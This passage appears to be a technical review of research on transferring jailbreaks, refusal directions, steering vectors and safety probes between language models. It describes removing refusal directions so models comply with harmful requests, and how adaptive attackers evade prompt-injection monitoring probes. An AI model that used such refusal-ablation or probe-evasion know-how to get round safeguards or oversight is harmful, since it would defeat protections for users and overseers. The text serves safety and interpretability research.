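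The correlation between anchor similarity and reduction in attack success also changes sign. Over 355 training runs, less similar anchors tended to reduce attack success more (correlation magnitude 0.39), but within a family, more similar anchors worked better (0.50). The within-family result fits the shared-geometry account, because a close relative shares more structure with the model that training can push it away from. The overall result is harder to fit, since a distant anchor shares little that training could remove. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that a close anchor gives a richer training signal and a distant one gives a more different target. Both are possible, but an account that can explain either sign gets little support from either result. Even an unchanged copy of the same model worked as an anchor, which suggests that moving away from the original weights in almost any direction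 may be enough.

### What relatives share

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that shared geometry mediates transfer. Similar safety training could instead explain the transfer, as in the twenty-model study, and so could shared training data or a shared base model.

They cite *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that overlapping training data drives both similarity and transfer. The study varied how much models' datasets and tasks overlapped. Its final version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports that both kinds of overlap are associated with greater similarity, clearly in image and text classification but more weakly in text generation. It links similarity to attack transfer only in vision models, so the evidence is weakest for text-generation models,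 which are the ones jailbreaks target.

If shared data does make language models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, it could do so through shared geometry. Two models might learn similar representations from the same text, and those representations might contain the flaw, in which case both explanations are right. The explanations compete only if the data also creates common weaknesses in another way, such as by teaching both models to continue certain phrases identically. Changing a model's geometry without changing its knowledge or refusals would separate the two explanations, but the repulsion experiment also changed the refusals.

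A shared base model could plausibly explain the results for the Mistral family, since most of its members started from the same weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a base model's activations can be used to predict whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the predictor, with about 75% accuracy or better for versions of Llama-2. Fine-tuned models apparently inherit some of their base model's weaknesses. But shared ancestry didn't guarantee transfer in the Llama group. Vicuna descends from Llama and has an RSA score of 0.93 with Llama-2, yet attacks transferred between them only 8% of the time in one direction and 1% in the other.

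Differences in safety training fit the results best. Hermes-2 and NeuralChat have a common ancestor and an RSA score of 0.97, but attacks from the source models succeeded 8 to 19% of the time on Hermes-2 and 60 to 82% on NeuralChat. The two models differ mainly in the training each received after the base model. Wertheizer and colleagues reach a similar view of attack strings reused on requests they weren't made for. The strings worked 51% of the time on Mistral but less than 1% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, and the paper's appendix attributes this to "insufficient safety training" rather than to a basic feature of how language models represent text.

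A better test of similarity would first estimate how effective each source's attacks are in general and how vulnerable each target is, then check whether similarity explains any of the transfer that these two factors don't. The paper already contains the results and similarity scores needed for this. The result would apply more directly to closed models than either correlation does, because a red-teamer testing a given closed model can choose only which open model to use as the source.

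## Refusal directions and steering vectors moved between models

Gupta and colleagues' rotation argument implies that a refusal direction copied between independently trained models should keep only about 1% of its effect.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried copying a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B to Llama-3-8B. LLaDA writes by filling in masked words across a passage instead of working from left to right. Removing the direction cut LLaDA's refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%, counted by stock refusal phrases. The same direction made no measurable difference to Llama. The researchers concluded that models with different architectures represent safety differently. That may be true, but a copied direction would probably also have had no effect between two models with the same architecture and different internal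 coordinates.

Most researchers fit a map from the source model's activations to the target model's and use it to convert the direction. If the converted direction still works in the target, the two models may share what it represents. But it can also work because the fitted map added something the models don't share.

### Stitching two networks together

The oldest version of this test is stitching, which joins the early layers of network $A$ to the later layers of network $B$ through a small map $S$:

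$$B_{>m}\circ S\circ A_{\le \ell}.$$

Researchers freeze both networks and train only $S$. The stitching penalty is how much worse the joined network does than $B$ does alone:

$$\text{penalty}=\min_S L\left(B_{>m}\circ S\circ A_{\le \ell}\right)-L(B),$$

where $L$ is the error on some task. If $B$ misclassifies 5% of images and the best joined network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty near zero means that $A$'s early layers supply what $B$'s later layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate.

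Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the test to image classifiers. They could stitch two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, at every layer with almost no penalty. The same was true of a network trained on labelled images and one that had learned its features without labels. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3%. When they replaced $A$ with an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so $S$ alone could not explain the low penalties.

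Unlike CKA, the stitching penalty also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse did not help. A stitch can also discard useless information, such as 1,000 added coordinates of random noise, which would lower a representation's CKA with other representations.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by using kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. The bound can explain why similar networks stitch well, but it doesn't imply that dissimilar networks stitch badly. Bansal and colleagues found layers with low CKA that still stitched well. The twenty-model jailbreak study had the same one-sided pattern.

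A low penalty can also be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, took activations from a late layer of one small image network and fed them into a much earlier layer of another. The joined networks could be highly accurate, although the early layer would normally receive quite different activations. The researchers suggest that the stitch doesn't learn to reproduce the second network's usual activations, and may instead find others that happen to lead to the right answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that ordinary stitching can succeed between models that rely on different cues, and that the stitch can exploit cues that neither model had learned.

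A map trained to preserve refusals could similarly connect two different mechanisms. Suppose the source model refuses requests that seem to have a harmful purpose, while the target model refuses requests that contain certain words. If every harmful prompt in the training set has both features, the map could match the two mechanisms perfectly on those prompts but would fail on a harmful request phrased in innocent words.

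One response is to train $S$ to reproduce $B$'s activations instead of the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this direct matching with training on the task and describes the drawbacks of task training. Much of the later work on language models uses direct matching.

### Small models steering larger ones

A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts, such as ones that show a behaviour and ones that don't. A refusal direction is one kind of steering vector.

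Steering vectors sometimes work in closely related models without any map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between versions of the same Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 base model. Most swaps produced a non-trivial share of the gain from the recipient model's own vectors. This fits the earlier result for soft prompts, which also carried over between fine-tuned versions of one model.

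For models of different sizes, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a fixed map is enough if the models share a tokenizer and training data. The map is affine, meaning a matrix plus a constant:

$$h_T(x)\approx A\,h_S(x)+p,$$

where $h_S(x)$ and $h_T(x)$ are the two models' activations for the same input at suitable layers. They fitted such maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models and a mixture that included chat data for the instruction-tuned ones. They then steered the larger model with vectors from the smaller one.

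On harmful requests, the transferred vector changed the larger model's behaviour about as much as the model's own vector did, although each point on the curve averages only 15 responses. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the model's preferences under the two vectors correlated strongly, with a low average error.

The correlations are less informative than they look. A model that strongly prefers one answer will tend to keep that preference under any weak steering, so its preferences under two vectors will correlate even if one vector does nothing. At zero strength, the correlation is exactly 1. A better measure would be the change caused by the borrowed vector divided by the change caused by the model's own vector.

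Bello and colleagues also support the hypothesis with an analysis of sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of feature vectors from a model's activations. Each Gemma model had a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 2,304 numbers per feature in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger. The best linear map from the larger model's dictionary to the smaller one's left an error of about 114, which the researchers considered small. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a size of $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. A fit with 3,584 free columns and 16,384 rows explains about 22% of the squared size of a completely unrelated dictionary, leaving an error of

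$$128\times\sqrt{1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}}\approx 113.$$

The reported error is therefore close to what chance would produce. Bello and colleagues got much larger errors from random matrices, but that may only be because those matrices had larger entries. A chance-level fit isn't surprising, because two separately trained dictionaries would not normally list their features in the same order. The steering results don't depend on this analysis.

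Other experiments succeeded less consistently. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, compared with the target model's own vectors, and tended to do better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. A pair of models can therefore share one direction and not another, so a single similarity score for the pair can't predict whether each will transfer.

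The evidence across families is mixed. *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) reports that concept vectors from larger models improved smaller ones in the Phi, Llama and Qwen families, whether or not the two models were related. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues moved vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off). They mainly used nonlinear maps and, according to Bello and colleagues, had mixed or negative results with affine ones.

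### What a fitted map can supply by itself

Another difference, which Bello and colleagues point out, is that Oozeer and colleagues trained their maps on the same data they used to find the steering vectors. Such a map can produce the target model's own vector even if the two models have very little in common.

Suppose a researcher runs the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models. Let the rows of $X$ be the source's activations and the rows of $Y$ the target's. Each model's refusal direction is its average harmful activation minus its average harmless one, so

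$$r_X=X^\top c,\qquad r_Y=Y^\top c,$$

where $c$ has a positive entry for every harmful prompt and a negative entry for every harmless one. Now fit a linear map $M$ so that $XM\approx Y$, and send the source's direction through it:

$$M^\top r_X=(XM)^\top c\approx Y^\top c=r_Y.$$

With 256 prompts and a source model 4,096 activations wide, the linear map has more than enough free weights to fit any target exactly, as long as the source's activations for those prompts are linearly independent. The "transferred" direction is then the target's own direction. With more prompts, an exact fit is no longer guaranteed, but a least-squares map still gives that same direction if a linear probe on the source's activations can predict exactly whether each prompt is harmful or harmless. Successful steering would then show only that the source's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.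 Ridge regression, which penalises large weights in the map, reduces this effect without eliminating it.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, recognise the problem and prefer a Procrustes map, which can only rotate. They argue that a rotation cannot create a direction. A rotation is much more constrained than a general linear map, because it must preserve every angle and length. But for any two directions, some rotation maps one onto the other. If the prompts differ mainly in harmfulness, the best-fitting rotation will tend to align the two models' harm directions, regardless of how well it aligns other directions.

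It is more convincing to test a map on something it wasn't fitted to. The experiments of Bello and colleagues partly do this by using general text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does so more fully. It fits a rotation to the vectors for one set of words, then steers other models with the vectors for held-out words that share no stem with the first set. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. The test concerns individual words, though, and a refusal policy may behave differently.

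### Refusal rebuilt from shared concepts

In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) described a donor model's refusal direction as a weighted mixture of twenty concepts, such as mathematics, negation and legal language. Cristofano then applied the same weights to the target model's own directions for those concepts to reconstruct a refusal direction in the target. This method doesn't require fitting a map between the two models' activations.

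The experiment covered eight donor–target pairs with six distinct targets. Without intervention, the targets refused 92 to 99% of harmful requests. Removing the reconstructed direction reduced refusals to 0% in the two same-family pairs and to between 1 and 14% in the six cross-family pairs. For example, refusals fell from 98% to 2% with Qwen3-VL-2B as the donor and Ministral-3-14B as the target, and from 95% to 14% with Qwen3-VL-8B as the donor and Ministral-3-3B as the target. Cristofano uses the label GPT-OSS-20B for an anonymised internal research model, so the result for that target is not evidence about OpenAI's open model of the same name.

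The controls for the second pair were as follows:

| Intervention on Ministral-3-3B | Change in refusals | Change in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed refusal direction | −81.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Random direction of the same length | −2.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Refusal direction at the wrong layers | −5.6 points | −12.5 points |
| Reconstructed direction for mathematics | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |

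These controls make it unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the model. Random directions also had little effect in three other pairs, lowering refusals by 0.8 to 3.2 points. The reported confidence intervals look too narrow, though this hardly matters with an effect of 81 points. With 300 prompts, the margin around 14% would be about four points, not the reported two.

It is less clear how much the donor contributed. Cristofano describes the transfer as using no harmful prompts and no information about refusals from the target. But one of the twenty concepts contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, another contrasts compliant answers with refusals, and a third includes stock refusal phrases, and Cristofano computed all three directions in the target. The directions being combined therefore already included something close to the target's own refusal direction, and the donor's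 mixture may have done little more than select it. Repeating the experiment without those concepts would be a much harder test, as would using the target's harmful-request concept alone, with no donor.

Cristofano also proposes ways to predict whether a transfer will succeed. One is to compare how strongly each model's refusal direction overlaps with each concept. In the pair where refusals fell from 98% to 2%, the two models' overlaps had a correlation of 0.865. The correlation is a plausible predictor, but Cristofano doesn't test whether pairs with higher correlations transfer better. Refusals fell sharply in all eight pairs, so there were few failures to test a predictor on.

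### Between attention and state-space models

Bosco and Srinivasan moved refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which process text in very different ways. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, while a state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba carries forward a running summary of them. The researchers measured how often removing the direction led to an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt.

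| Source and target | No intervention | Target's own direction | Borrowed direction | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
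| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The borrowed direction had between 61% and 159% of the effect of the target's own direction. It outperformed the target's own direction in all three transfers into a transformer, so the target's own direction is not an upper limit. Averaging over prompts is a convenient way to estimate a refusal direction, but a different estimate can work better.

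These transfers used a general linear map fitted to harmful and harmless prompts, so the map itself may have produced part of the effect. Bosco and Srinivasan's random control can't rule this out. They sent a random source direction through the same map, then removed any component along the target's refusal direction so that the map couldn't add refusal to the control. But if the map can add refusal to a random direction, it can also add it to the transferred one. Reporting the control's effect before that correction would show how large the problem is.

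They repeated the experiment with a rotation for every target that wasn't a pure transformer. Llama's direction raised unsafe answers in Falcon-Mamba to 44.0%, compared with 9.0% for the random control, so the effect doesn't need the extra freedom of a general linear map. The other targets gave less consistent results. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, Llama's direction produced 54.7% unsafe answers and the control produced 32.3%, which suggests that the model's refusals are easy to disrupt in general. In Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers, removing the direction from the output of the state-space layers produced 93.3% unsafe answers, compared with 22.8% for the control. At the attention layers, the rates were 16.7% and 8.9%.

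The researchers' measure of alignment did not predict these differences. They also used the rotation to transfer a probe for harmful requests, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.00) in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Because the score was the same for all three, it could not show in which model the borrowed direction would have the largest advantage over the random control. That advantage ranged from about 8 to 70 percentage points.

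As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, and the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, so correct pairing matters. But if this paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it mismatched the labels as well as the content. Shuffling prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups would keep the labels matched and remove everything else that the models share. If the transferred direction still worked, the map would need only the source model's distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

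### Using similarity to match layers

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of deciding which layers of two models correspond. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, which give 42 pairs, counting each direction separately. They fitted the maps between the models' activations to about 1,000 general conversations, so the maps could not have learned refusal directions from labelled harmful prompts.

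Most earlier methods match layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway point of each model. Sudakov and colleagues trained a network to choose the combination of layers for each prompt. It usually used a group of neighbouring layers, and restricting it to one layer made the alignment worse. A similarity score from one layer of each model may therefore miss some of what the two models share.

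One of the alternatives used CKA to weight the layers, and it did much worse than relative depth. For models of similar size, the researchers mapped a prompt's activations into the other model and checked whether they were the closest match to that model's real activations for the same prompt. This was true in 46% of cases with CKA, 92% with relative depth and 97% with the learned combination. The learned combination also transferred refusal vectors best on all three sets of harmful prompts, followed by relative depth. CKA may have done poorly because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the weights spread over too many of them.

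This directly tests whether measured similarity helps to transfer an intervention, and here similarity was a worse guide than counting layers. The test does not settle whether CKA predicts which pairs of models will transfer well. Pairs that included Gemma aligned less well than the others, but the steering results are averages over all pairs, so they can't show whether refusal vectors also transferred less well to and from Gemma. The researchers could calculate the correlation between alignment and transfer from their 42 alignment scores and 42 steering results.

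Methods that achieved better alignment usually steered better too, but alignment does not always predict what will transfer. In one alignment test, a method based on optimal transport recovered the correct prompt only about 3% of the time, compared with 73% for relative depth. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at transferring a probe for false answers between models of similar size (0.642 and 0.646 AUROC, respectively).

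### One model in several languages

Refusal directions can fail to carry over even within a single model, where no mapping between models is needed. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, found that they carried over between languages. The study translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and computed refusal directions from several of them. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts made models comply with around 90% or more of harmful requests in every language in which they had reliably refused before. English directions also worked across languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so they needed little correction for differences in coordinates.

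Yoruba was the exception among the languages tested, because the models already complied with most harmful requests in it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

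High initial compliance makes raw results misleading. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92% of Tajik requests, which sounds like a successful intervention but is no change at all. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining gap to full compliance each direction closed:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{compliance after}-\text{compliance before}}{1-\text{compliance before}}.$$

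A value of 1 means that no refusals were left, and a negative value means that refusals increased. Applying the formula to all of Ivanova's results gives:

| Language of the direction | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

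Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusals in any language. That is fair for Bashkir, but the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 25 to 72%. The large negative values exaggerate small changes because there were few refusals to remove. For example, the Bashkir direction's value of −1.30 on Bashkir requests corresponds to a fall in compliance from 88 to 72%.

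The English and Bashkir directions were almost perpendicular at the layer Ivanova used, with a cosine of about −0.01. The English direction still removed most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference.

More likely, the Bashkir direction was a poor estimate of a refusal direction. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts captures refusal only if the model tends to refuse the harmful ones, and in Bashkir it rarely did. The model may use one refusal mechanism for all four languages, which researchers can find from English prompts but not from Bashkir ones. If the same is true between models, a source model that refuses harmful prompts reliably will provide a better direction than one that doesn't, even if the second is more similar to the target.

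*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found a related difference between reading and steering, for grammar rather than refusals. Over 272 ordered pairs of languages within a model, probes trained on one language were less accurate on another the more the languages' syntax differed (a correlation of −0.66). Steering also worked across languages, but its strength didn't depend on how much their syntax differed. A measure of similarity that predicts whether a probe will transfer may therefore do little to predict whether a steering direction will.

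### What outsiders can carry over to a closed model

In these experiments, every successful transfer between independently developed models required the target's activations. Bello and colleagues, Bosco and Srinivasan, and Sudakov and colleagues needed them to fit their maps, and Cristofano needed them to compute the target's concept directions. Sudakov and colleagues note that only the provider could use their method on a closed model. Cristofano suggests looking for approximations that work through a public interface but doesn't test any.

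Although outsiders can't transfer a refusal direction to a closed model, there is fairly good evidence that it has one. Researchers have found directions that affect refusals in transformers, state-space models, a recurrent model and a model that generates text by filling in masks, from several developers. But most of these models have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, and a larger closed model may spread refusal over more directions. Joad and colleagues found some of this spread even in a small model.

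The developer, or an outside assessor with access to activations, could check the hypothesis directly. They would gain little from using another model's direction, because they could compute the model's own. They could still use the findings from open models to decide what to look for and which controls to run: a random direction, the wrong layers, an unrelated concept, and the model's own direction for comparison.

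## Safety probes moved between models

Copying a probe's weights unchanged from one model to another fails, as the rotation argument predicts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained linear probes to detect unsafe answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, then applied each model's probe to the other. The average AUROC over two datasets and both directions of transfer was 0.497, no better than guessing. Probes should still be easier to move between models than refusal directions, because a probe only reads activations and the target model doesn't have to respond to it.

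Closely related models are an exception. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied base-model probes unchanged to distilled versions of the same models. The probes still worked, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. Further training can still weaken a probe. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, the AUROC of ordinary safety probes fell by about 0.05 to 0.10.

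To move a probe between two independently trained models, researchers need to put both models' activations into common coordinates. They can rotate one model's activations onto the other's, or describe each input by how it relates to a shared set of examples.

### Carrying a probe across a rotation

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used rotations. They studied six open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which give 30 pairs when each direction counts separately. For each pair, they ran the same 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models, subtracted each model's average activation, and computed the Procrustes map. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the source's and target's activations for sentence $i$, the map is the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that minimises

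$$\sum_{i=1}^{600}\lVert Ra_i-b_i\rVert^2.$$

For example, suppose two sentences have activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the source model, and (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in the target model. A quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$, maps the source activations exactly onto the target ones. A source probe that flags a request if its second activation is positive has weights (0, 1). The same rotation changes these weights to (−1, 0), so in the target the probe flags a request if its first activation is negative.

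A harmful request at (3, 2) in the source would be at (−2, 3) in the target. The rotated probe gives it a score of 2, the same as the original probe gave it in the source. The probe's original weights would fail in the target, as in the earlier example of a rotated copy.

The 600 sentences have no safety labels. This avoids a problem in some of the refusal-direction experiments, where a map fitted to harmful and harmless prompts could produce the target's own refusal direction. Here the transferred probe works only if the rotation that aligns the models' representations of ordinary prose also aligns their representations of harmfulness. However, 600 sentences span at most 599 directions after centring, and the map discards any part of the probe outside them.

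### Properties of the text

Alpman and Altun compared mean-shift probes with logistic regression probes. A mean-shift probe is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other, which is also how a refusal direction is calculated. A logistic regression probe uses the weights that best separate the source's training examples.

They report how much of a native probe's above-chance performance the transferred probe keeps, where a native probe is one trained on the target with labels:

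$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{transferred AUROC}-0.5}{\text{native AUROC}-0.5}.$$

These are the results for the first 12 pairs, which cover the Qwen and Gemma models:

| What the probe distinguishes | Native mean-shift | Transferred mean-shift | Retention | Transferred logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
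| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True and false statements | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

Adding Llama and OLMo gave 18 more pairs, all across families, and retention for mean-shift probes was similar, at 87 to 99%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide losses at the threshold a developer would use. With the threshold set so that 5% of safe requests trigger an alarm, the transferred mean-shift probe caught 81% of the unsafe requests that have safe lookalikes, compared with 86% for the native probe and 51% for the transferred logistic probe. The threshold also needs to be set on safe requests similar to those the probe will screen. When Alpman and Altun set it using harmless prompts from a different dataset, the transferred probe raised false alarms on 31% of safe requests and the native one on 27%.

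The simpler probe probably transfers better because logistic regression can give large weights to low-variance directions, along which activations barely change, if they help to separate the source model's training examples. Alpman and Altun found that models agree much less on these directions than on high-variance ones, so a probe that performs better on the source model can perform worse after transfer. In one test on true and false statements, using 300 training examples instead of 30 raised a lightly regularised probe's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 within a model, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 after transfer.

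Transfer was harder for prompt injections. Mean-shift probes trained on one collection of injections and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.78 after transfer, compared with 0.89 for native probes. Fitting the rotation on 600 texts that mixed prose, code, dialogue and several languages nearly closed the gap. On injections hidden in documents of about 4,000 tokens, transferred probes scored 0.72 to 0.76, but native probes trained on short texts scored only 0.77, so transfer accounts for little of the weak performance. Alpman and Altun did not establish what accounts for the rest.

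An attacker who adapts to the monitor is a bigger problem. After the attacker made 20 attempts to evade detection, the transferred probe caught 50% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a native probe caught 83%.

### Properties of the model

Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model that receives it, but sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user) does. Alpman and Altun tested probes that predict sycophancy, using the four Qwen and Gemma models and 300 prompts containing a user's opinion. Logistic probes' scores fell from 0.82 on the model they were trained on to 0.62 on another, and mean-shift probes' scores fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

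Such a drop could occur because the probe's direction doesn't transfer through the rotation, or because the target complies with different prompts from the source. To separate these causes, the researchers left the probe in the source model but scored its predictions against the target's behaviour. This test involves no rotation, so any loss must come from differences in the models' behaviour. The further loss after rotating the probe into the target comes from the direction failing to transfer.

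| Prompts and probe | Native | Source's activations, target's behaviour | Transferred | Share of drop due to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300, logistic | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 64% |
| All 300, mean-shift | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 31% |
| Opinion conflicts with both models, logistic | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 51% |
| Opinion conflicts with both models, mean-shift | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 98% |

Differences in the models' behaviour explain almost two-thirds of the drop from 0.82 to 0.62. The 98% is the most favourable of the four results and comes from prompts where the user contradicts both models. On those prompts, the two models made the same choice about 70% of the time. How much of the drop behaviour explains is uncertain because the data cover only 32 factual claims and 12 pairs of models, and for mean-shift probes on all 300 prompts the confidence interval for the effect of behaviour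 includes zero.

Even a perfect map between the two models' representations could not remove this part of the loss. A sycophancy probe built on an open model would predict when that model gives in to users, so a closed model's developer would need examples of the closed model's own behaviour to correct the probe.

### Better-fitting maps, worse probes

A rotation can match two models' activations exactly only if their geometry is identical. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps matched the activations more closely but transferred probes less well. The table shows results for all 30 model pairs with 600 sentences. Fit is the average cosine between a mapped activation and the real one on sentences not used to fit the map, and AUROC is the average for mean-shift probes on the four tasks.

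| Map | Fit | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after equalising variances | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 |

With 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps still fitted better but reached only 0.849 to 0.875, compared with 0.891 for the rotation, so too little data doesn't explain the result.

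Alpman and Altun attribute the loss to shrinkage. Ridge regression shrinks each direction of the input by a factor of

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the sum of squared activations along that direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of its penalty on large weights. If $s$ is large, the factor is close to 1. If $s$ is small, the map loses little accuracy by nearly ignoring the direction. In these experiments, ridge regression multiplied the quarter of directions with the most variance by 0.88 on average, and the quarter with the least by 0.12.

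Suppose harmful requests sit 2 units higher than harmless ones along both a high-variance and a low-variance direction. Within each group, activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 along the first direction and 1 along the second. A mean-shift probe weights the two directions equally, so the groups' mean scores differ by 4, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ within each group, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Mapping the probe to another model with ridge regression changes the weights from (1, 1) to about (0.88, 0.12). The difference in means falls to 2, but the standard deviation only falls to 2.6, so the AUROC drops to 0.70. The map shrinks the weight on the second direction, which separates the groups better, because neutral sentences vary little along it.

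A rotation doesn't have this effect because it scales every direction equally. Equalising the variances causes the opposite problem by enlarging the low-variance directions, where the models agree least.

Shrinkage is a plausible explanation, but parts of the evidence for it are weak. About 97% of the variation in the neutral sentences lay in the top quarter of directions, while 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths-difficulty probe lay outside that quarter. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, ridge regression should hurt the maths probe more, but with 600 sentences it lowered that probe's AUROC by only about 0.01, compared with about 0.06 for the truthfulness probe. The paper doesn't report these shares for the two harmfulness probes, so it's unclear how much of the safety signal lies in low-variance directions.

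Alpman and Altun also compared each transferred probe with the target's own mean-shift direction. With 20,000 sentences, the average cosine was 0.43 for the rotation and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the flexible maps. But cosine predicts performance poorly. As the number of sentences grew from 600 to 20,000, the cosine for ridge regression fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87. A more direct test would be to set all the stretch factors in the ridge map to the same value and check whether the probes' performance recovered.

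A probe can transfer well despite having a low cosine with the native probe. After rotation, the maths-difficulty probe had a cosine of about 0.13 with the native probe, yet it kept about 95% of the native probe's above-chance performance. Two probes with weights (1, 2.6, 0) and (1, 0, 2.6) also have a cosine of 0.13, but they rank problems identically if only the first activation varies, because the larger weights multiply activations that stay the same. A cosine of 0.13 is also well above chance for models this wide. The 95% figure is approximate because the test used only 108 problems.

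Adding sentences improved the rotation's fit from 0.60 to 0.65 and slightly improved transfer, so a better fit isn't harmful in itself. Fit was a misleading way to choose between kinds of map, and the paper doesn't test whether fit can identify which pairs of models will transfer well.

### Describing inputs by their angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a set of example inputs, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new input $x$ by its angle to each anchor $a_j$:

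$$r_j(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert},$$

where $g$ joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector. This is called a relative representation. In two dimensions, an input at (3, 2) is about 34° from an anchor at (1, 0) and 56° from one at (0, 1). Rotating the model's activations moves all three points together, so the angles stay the same. With 600 anchors, every model describes an input with 600 angles, whatever its width or depth, and a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's.

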